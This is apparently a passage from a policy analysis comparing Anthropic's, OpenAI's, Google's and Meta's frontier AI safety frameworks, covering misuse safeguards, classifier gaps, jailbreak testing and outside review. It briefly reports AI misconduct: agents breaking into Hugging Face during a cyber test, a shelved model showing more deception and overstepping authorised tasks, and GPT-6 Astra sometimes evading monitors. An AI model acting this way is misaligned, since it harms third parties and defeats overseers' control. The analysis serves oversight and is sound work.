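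Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Under the 2025 standard, it instead assessed whether its safeguards met a set of requirements. A company that weighs benefits can accept a larger risk if it thinks the benefits are larger, and the policy sets no level of risk above which Anthropic must stop.

Anthropic also doesn't have to publish a report with each new model, and the information in a report may be up to 30 days old on publication. It must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

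The company's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. As in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after approving the report.

Anthropic faces stricter rules if it concludes that AI systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies proceeding partly because other companies' systems pose much of that risk anyway. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about other companies' systems plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

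This is a useful check on risk creep, because executives need permission to rely mainly on the recklessness of competitors. But the executives also approve the report that makes the argument, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so they have considerable influence over whether the marginal argument appears to play a major or minor role.

### Eleven months without classifiers

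Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives an example of how a case for safeguards can fail even if nobody beats the classifiers. The classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the people with access, but many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the attackers in Anthropic's more basic weapons threat model.

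A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging, so Anthropic's monitoring could not catch the problem. The company acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. With the classifiers off, that attacker would not have needed to spend 33 hours finding a universal jailbreak.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

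Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is probably right, but the conclusion depends heavily on how well one model could detect dangerous messages. Someone who split a plan into innocent-looking questions might have escaped notice. Anthropic also now considers it more likely that other problems of this kind exist without its knowledge.

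In its first Risk Report, published in February, Anthropic did not consider these platforms. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" rather than "very low". In its February policy, Anthropic had also promised to maintain protections that were not running on these platforms, so a more robust classifier would have made no difference there.

In another incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without classifiers to block dangerous biology content. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

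The August report also covers novel chemical and biological weapons, which would normally require rare expertise to develop. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not cross its threshold, which it changed in May. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now the model must "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could work without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

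By this measure, Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach, and a model that gives "significant uplift" might have crossed the old one. But the threshold also became broader, because it now includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one concerned only weapons with the potential to do far more damage. The change matters because crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to extend its protections to more kinds of use and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

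### When outside review is compulsory

Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version is "significantly redacted". For a model to count as highly capable, Anthropic must conclude that one of two things has happened:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research.

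A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information so important that readers cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition.

These conditions are poorly suited to misuse. Anthropic could remove every detail about failures of its biology classifiers from the public report, and the policy would not require a review as long as no model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The main remedy is the Trust's power, gained in April 2026, to request a review of any Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not used it by the time of the August report.

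The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. Together they see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days, covering the quality of the evidence and reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They may criticise both the report and the company's conduct, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

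The outside reviewers cannot delay a release. They receive the report at about the same time as the board, normally after the executives have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and Trust consider the report.

The policy also keeps the annual outside review of procedural compliance. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report. Before July, the policy committed Anthropic to giving it to everyone with regular clearance. All staff can report violations anonymously.

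### METR's reviews

The main test of outside review so far covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, rather than misuse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low.

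But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the main reason for it will no longer apply once models become capable enough.

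Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review should reveal such differences, because someone who read only the public report could have been too optimistic.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's publication review. Still, a veto is hard to reconcile with the freedom that the policy promises reviewers in compulsory reviews.

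METR had much more access for its work on automated AI research, published in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Disagreements like this matter because whether Anthropic must obtain a review depends on its own judgement of how far AI can automate research.

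The extra access gave the public little more to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that these redactions existed and publish its broad conclusions about risk, but readers must largely take those conclusions on trust.

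Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to serve as its outside reviewer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. METR disclosed both facts. The policy bars reviewers who are relatives, romantic partners or housemates of Anthropic staff, but not friends.

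In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October review suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic despite its ties to the company. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a damning review but cannot stop a release.

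A similar review of biological misuse would probably be harder for Anthropic to pass. METR could rely on the models' limited capabilities when it considered misalignment, but Anthropic already says it cannot make a strong argument that its models are too weak to help with biological weapons, so reviewers would have to decide whether the safeguards work.

### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

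Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expects some people to be upset that the company is moving away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because he thought some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Williams and Freund describe one way this could happen. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, even if it had, because the declaration could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

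Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the rewrite. They worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also show the world that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified deployment would probably get much less attention. Many people had believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

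They also point out that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong requirements for future models, which it could relax if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and relied on the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports, and note that Anthropic has not lowered its existing protections. But they object that the company is still "grading its own homework". They suggest that it could have made other firm promises, such as requiring board approval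 to deploy models above a certain level of capability.

The argument for honesty is convincing for safeguards that no company can build alone, but much less so for safeguards against novices seeking help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for competitors and at reasonable cost. It could have kept its promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose safeguards against novices were inadequate, and abandoned only the promises it thought impossible to keep.

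## OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from deploying a model with certain dangerous abilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic dropped this kind of rule in 2026, but OpenAI has kept it. The framework also requires staff to set a target for every safeguard, which Anthropic's 2025 standard did not. But it doesn't include the targets themselves, and the chief executive decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

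Version 2 of the framework dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its thresholds in September 2026. The company plans to revise the framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported this as an admission that the framework was outdated, which goes further than OpenAI's wording.

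### Severe harm and the High thresholds

The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would not qualify. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures for smaller harms.

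OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. In biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, like Anthropic's 2023 baseline.

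In cybersecurity, OpenAI classifies a model as High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in this area. A dispute arose over whether the company had followed its own framework for that model.

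OpenAI sets no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons. In 2025, it moved them to a list of areas for further research, on the grounds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about these weapons.

### A target for every safeguard

OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm, then assign safeguards to each one. For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold".

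Suppose one danger is a novice who keeps asking the model why a virus culture has died. Staff might use a classifier to block the answers and require it to catch at least 95% of them in a test. A classifier that caught only 91% would not meet the requirement.

This comes closer to a measured target than anything in Anthropic's policies. But the framework gives no efficacy thresholds, even as examples, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the ones it sets. So an outsider who learned that the classifier caught 91% of dangerous answers couldn't tell whether that met OpenAI's threshold.

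The framework doesn't say what happens if a safeguard misses its target, so even an employee who knew the target might struggle to show that missing it should stop the release. The framework also doesn't require staff to set the threshold before they see the results. The order of the steps suggests that they should, but only the pass marks for capability tests are explicitly "pre-determined". For safeguards, staff could in principle see a result of 91% and then set the threshold at 90%.

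Staff compile their findings in a Safeguards Report, which links each danger to its safeguards, describes how well they work, notes limitations in the evidence, and assesses the residual risk. The framework has no scale for residual risk, so staff could describe it as "low" in one report and give a probability in another.

Overall risk is also hard to work out from tests of individual safeguards. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a classifier, tested separately, catches 90% of dangerous answers, only 1% of requests get through, provided the two safeguards fail independently. But a request disguised as ordinary vaccine research might get past both. If every disguise that gets past the model also gets past the classifier, 10% of requests get through.

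Still, testing safeguards separately is probably better than OpenAI's earlier method of rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, which OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refused every plainly worded question would look safe on those tests even if a simple jailbreak made it answer them all.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. The new process requires more analysis but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

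### Three claims that can justify a release

For every plausible known route to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to support at least one of three claims, which it calls robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. The framework gives examples of how to test each claim but doesn't require OpenAI to use any of them.

To claim robustness, OpenAI must show that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model. This might be because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, or because its developers removed the dangerous knowledge. OpenAI suggests red-teaming that records "success per resources", which could show, for example, that an expert needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Other evidence could include the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases and results from bounties and benchmarks. All of this evidence shows how difficult misuse is, but someone still has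 to decide how much difficulty is enough to support the claim.

Under usage monitoring, the model may sometimes help an attacker, but OpenAI has to stop the attacker before the misuse reaches an "unacceptable scale". The framework suggests measuring a monitor's recall, which is the share of dangerous conversations it flags, and its precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Other measures include how quickly human reviewers act, how long OpenAI takes to patch a known jailbreak, and how many accounts red-teamers can create without detection.

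High recall can be misleading without these other measures. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and a monitor flags 95 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Human reviewers who work through the flags in random order could easily reach an attacker too late. Monitoring is also much less effective against someone who needs a single answer than against someone who needs help for weeks.

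Trust-based access depends on the claim that the people who can use the model won't misuse it in a way that risks severe harm. OpenAI might check identities, admit only established customers, or give some users access to fewer of the model's capabilities. The only test OpenAI suggests in the framework is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. Seeing no abuse among the first users is weak evidence if malicious users are rare. If one customer in 10,000 is malicious, there is a 95% chance that the first 500 include none.

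Because one claim per danger is enough, OpenAI could in principle release a model that never refuses, as long as its monitoring was good enough. The claims only have to cover known routes of attack, so OpenAI could also meet the criterion and then suffer an attack by a route nobody had thought of.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

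The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can decide without it. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could reject it and replace the members when their terms ended.

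The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, review a decision and, where necessary, have the board reverse it. On paper, this is a stronger check than the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which only required executives to inform the board. But a release doesn't need the committee's approval in advance.

OpenAI also doesn't promise to tell the public if the chief executive overrules the advisory group. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, which would make a disagreement harder to keep secret within the company. Any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms one.

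If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence after a release that the safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to withdrawing the model in the meantime, or to any deadline for the review.

### Outside testers and careless rivals

OpenAI will have outsiders test its safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and that "high quality" testing is available. It says it may seek such tests "in particular" for models above a High threshold, but it could release such a model without any outside testing and still comply with its policy. It must publish some information about the safeguards on these models, though it may summarise or redact it to protect safety or its intellectual property.

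The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this.

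The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would barely constrain OpenAI if a competitor released the weights of a dangerous model with no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would be more protective. The decision would then depend mainly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI would be judging its own effect on a risk that others had already raised.

Public acknowledgement is a more useful condition because outsiders can check it, but OpenAI may be able to avoid it. When the advisory group assesses any release, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' dangerous models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could therefore conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because similar help is already available elsewhere. The framework doesn't make clear whether OpenAI would have to announce this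 as a lowering of its requirements.

This partly undoes the benefit of the fixed 2021 baseline, which prevents risk creep when OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI can still consider the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### From GPT-5 to a Critical model

In 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had already done with ChatGPT Agent. Its framework doesn't require this much caution, since the advisory group can judge the evidence as a whole.

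OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it was still describing the update as future work.

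OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and continued other work on Astra under stricter controls. It had earlier paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in that incident. Whether the continued work on Astra complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI settled on a Critical standard, and the framework doesn't require it to publish the standard or the date.

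On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's case draws on all three of the framework's claims. For robustness, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. For monitoring, it relies on classifiers, investigations after the fact and a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock. It also gave access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to people doing defensive work.

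The improvement in refusals is large, but *Path to Astra* doesn't say what rate OpenAI had required. A single refusal rate is also a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is not an estimate of the real risk, because real attempts aren't independent and classifiers should stop some of the model's answers.

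OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a better test. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts. This is close to the "success per resources" measure the framework suggests. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those OpenAI used to train it. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in the released product, so they measure only one layer of protection.

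OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. The card warns that earlier models were bound to do badly on this set, because OpenAI had created the prompts to defeat those models. Comparisons with them can therefore make Astra look better than it is. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training.

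### The version OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

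This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can stop an important product. But the failure concerned what the model might do on its own initiative, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would refuse to release a model because people could misuse it. The delay to GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of that, although misuse was only part of the reason.

It is also hard to tell how strict the alignment standard was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the company released GPT-6 Astra despite finding that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. That may have been reasonable, since Astra otherwise respected restrictions better than its predecessor. But without a published limit, outsiders can't say why Astra passed and the next model failed.

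### What outside testers found in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model, with its biology classifiers switched off, scored about 61% on difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The model's score excludes questions it refused to answer, so it measures the model's capability rather than what the public can get from it.

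SecureBio also tested whether the model would help someone evade the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. The early version, without the classifiers, refused only 2.1% of requests, while previous models had refused all of them under the same conditions. Sometimes the new model replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion. SecureBio points out that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

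With OpenAI's full safeguards switched on, the system blocked every request, so it is unclear whether the early version would have failed the framework's criterion. OpenAI could have argued that its classifiers were enough, since it needs only one successful claim for each danger. SecureBio argues that the model should also refuse, because users might jailbreak the classifiers and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. This is a strong argument for having both layers, but it is impossible to tell whether 2.1% was a failure under OpenAI's rules without a published efficacy threshold for refusals.

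SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, four days after it got access. On 6 November, it received updated versions, including one that refused every request in the test even without classifiers. OpenAI released the model eleven days later. Outside testing evidently improved the safeguards, although SecureBio had no power to delay the release.

The perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than it would have been on the first attempt, because OpenAI knew by then what kind of request the model had failed to refuse, and an attacker may try a different kind. More worrying, a protection that had worked perfectly in earlier models almost disappeared in a new one. OpenAI's framework lets it reuse safeguards from previous releases and expects most releases to need few new ones. Reuse is sensible for a classifier that runs separately from the model, but the model's own refusals need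 retesting with each release.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules explaining how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. California later sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in.

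OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm much more broadly. Its definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident, so the chemical attack that killed 200 people would now count.

But the capability levels barely change. The middle of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold, including the novice and the 2021 baseline, and the top tier repeats the Critical one. The broader definition therefore doesn't make a model reach High any sooner, but it could still affect how OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, because OpenAI must now consider smaller attacks.

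The new framework also restates the criterion for release so that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The company must allow for "appropriate safety margins", and its only example is its practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. This margin covers error about what a model can do, but there is no equivalent for error about how well the safeguards work.

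The most useful addition is a written justification for accepting the risk, which must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". For example, OpenAI might write that its case fails if a universal jailbreak stays public for more than three days. Neither earlier framework required OpenAI to name such conditions, and naming them would make its case much easier to refute. How much outsiders gain depends on whether OpenAI publishes the conditions, which the new framework doesn't clearly promise.

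OpenAI also commits to reconsidering its report on each of its most capable models every six months, and sooner for models covered by EU law if something materially undermines the case for accepting their risks. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts to test safeguards or advise on a release, but it does not commit to doing so.

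## Google DeepMind and Meta: internal judgement of remaining risk

Like OpenAI, Google and Meta make release depend on the risk that remains after safeguards. Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, requires this risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Meta defines its target more precisely. It also publishes an example of a pass mark, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies don't include. Both companies judge internally whether a model meets the target.

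### Google's two kinds of threshold

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as its main thresholds. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

The three misuse CCLs cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Google still calls the manipulation CCL exploratory. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline like Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

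Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 100 expected deaths. The framework doesn't specify whether that counts as severe, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm by a number of deaths and a sum of money.

In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Among the misuse risks, only CBRN has one. The new level is useful because the older thresholds did not cover a model that could help someone kill dozens of people but not thousands. But Google doesn't say where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, which matters because only a model at a CCL needs a safety case.

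Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before its next full assessment. After an alert, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant, it may move the alert threshold. Moving it is sensible if the original test was too easy, but it means an alert doesn't by itself require stronger safeguards.

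### How much risk is "acceptable"

For a model at either kind of level, Google builds safeguards, tests them with automated attacks and red-teaming, and assesses the residual risk. The assessment can take into account how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how often people attempt this kind of misuse, how many people will have access, and what other public models offer. For a model at a CCL, Google also prepares a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level.

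Google considers the safeguards adequate if the evidence "suggests" that the "increase in likelihood of harm" from the release "has been reduced to an acceptable level". It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". In an earlier post, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that safety cases show how risks have fallen to "manageable levels", which is no easier to test than "an acceptable level".

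It is hard to think of a test result that would show Google had failed to meet this criterion. If testers found a universal jailbreak for a Gemini model in three hours, Google could reply that few people attempt such attacks, that the release is small, or that another public model gives the same help without a jailbreak. The framework allows all three replies, and any of them might be true.

The clear violations of Google's own rules would be procedural, such as publicly releasing a model at a CCL without a safety case or before the responsible body had accepted the residual risk.

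The most troubling reply in Google's framework is that the marginal risk of a release is "likely low" if similarly capable models have few safeguards. Google therefore compares a model with a world without AI when deciding whether the model is dangerous, but not when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, but OpenAI must announce publicly when it formally lowers its requirements because of a competitor. Google doesn't have to announce anything, and it judges for itself whether the other model is as useful for an attack as Gemini.

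The framework says only that the "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the risk. A passage on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and says that responsibilities are "clearly defined", but it names no committee or executive, so an outsider who obtained the approval for a release couldn't use the framework to check whether the right people had signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say who makes the final decision.

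Google involves outside experts "as needed" and doesn't promise to publish its safety cases. It "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". After release, Google may update the safety case in response to incidents and must resubmit important changes to the same governance body. The framework doesn't say when Google would have to withdraw a model.

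### What Google published about Gemini

Google can deploy a model without having to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, because it requires a safety case only once a model reaches a CCL. For example, the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, states that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not "the levels of uplift required for the CCL". Google continued to apply safeguards against cyber misuse.

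That statement gives a conclusion without figures. To check it, an outsider would need the model's score, the alert threshold, and the amount of uplift that Google would count as reaching the CCL. To check the safeguards, the outsider would also need to know how often the safeguards fail under attack and how much remaining risk Google was willing to accept.

Google may not have a precise figure for the last of these. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the previous model, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are scarce. It used the estimates to prioritize scenarios. They seem good enough for that, but a poor basis for claiming that a particular release is acceptably safe. Google could still have set a limit on something it can measure, as Anthropic did.

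Google has since published more detail in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model separately against the CBRN CCL and the new TCL. The report also covers independent external testing, the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms in tests, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. The framework doesn't require Google to publish such a report. But even complete test results can't show whether a model met Google's criterion unless Google also states how much risk it was prepared to accept.

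A later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, shows how limiting who has access to a model can act as a safeguard. At the end of October 2026, only cyber defenders had access (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). On 10 November, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Google's framework says small private releases may pose "substantially less risk" than public ones. It also lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the risk. This is reasonable, since a small vetted group is much less likely to include an attacker than the general public. But that benefit disappears when everyone gets access, so Google needs stronger evidence to approve a public release than a private one.

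### Meta's target

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios and the abilities a model would need to help in them. One scenario is a small cell learning to carry out complex laboratory work.

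Meta rates a model before adding safeguards. A model is High risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it could be a material factor in it. It is Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if the model could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned release. A model that couldn't substantially contribute to any scenario is "moderate or lower".

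Meta will release a High or Critical model only when safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated" and reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model. This target is clearer than Google's "acceptable level" because Meta defines it. If a small group used a released Meta model, with its safeguards running, to make a chemical weapon they couldn't otherwise have made, that would be strong evidence that the safeguards had failed.

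Before release, however, someone has to judge whether the safeguarded model could be a "material factor". That judgement is still based largely on argument, though Meta adds some measured targets.

### How Meta validates safeguards

Meta tests safeguards against "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities match the planned release. If people can use a model only through Meta's systems, these adversaries use the best available jailbreaks, manual or automated. For biology and chemistry, Meta requires "defensible evidence" that the model reliably refuses questions covering the relevant scenarios, including under typical attacks.

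The framework illustrates this with BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support the development of biological weapons. Meta's criteria include the model refusing or responding safely to at least 80% of the questions in ordinary testing, and at least 40% "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical collection. Meta may demand more for riskier models or releases.

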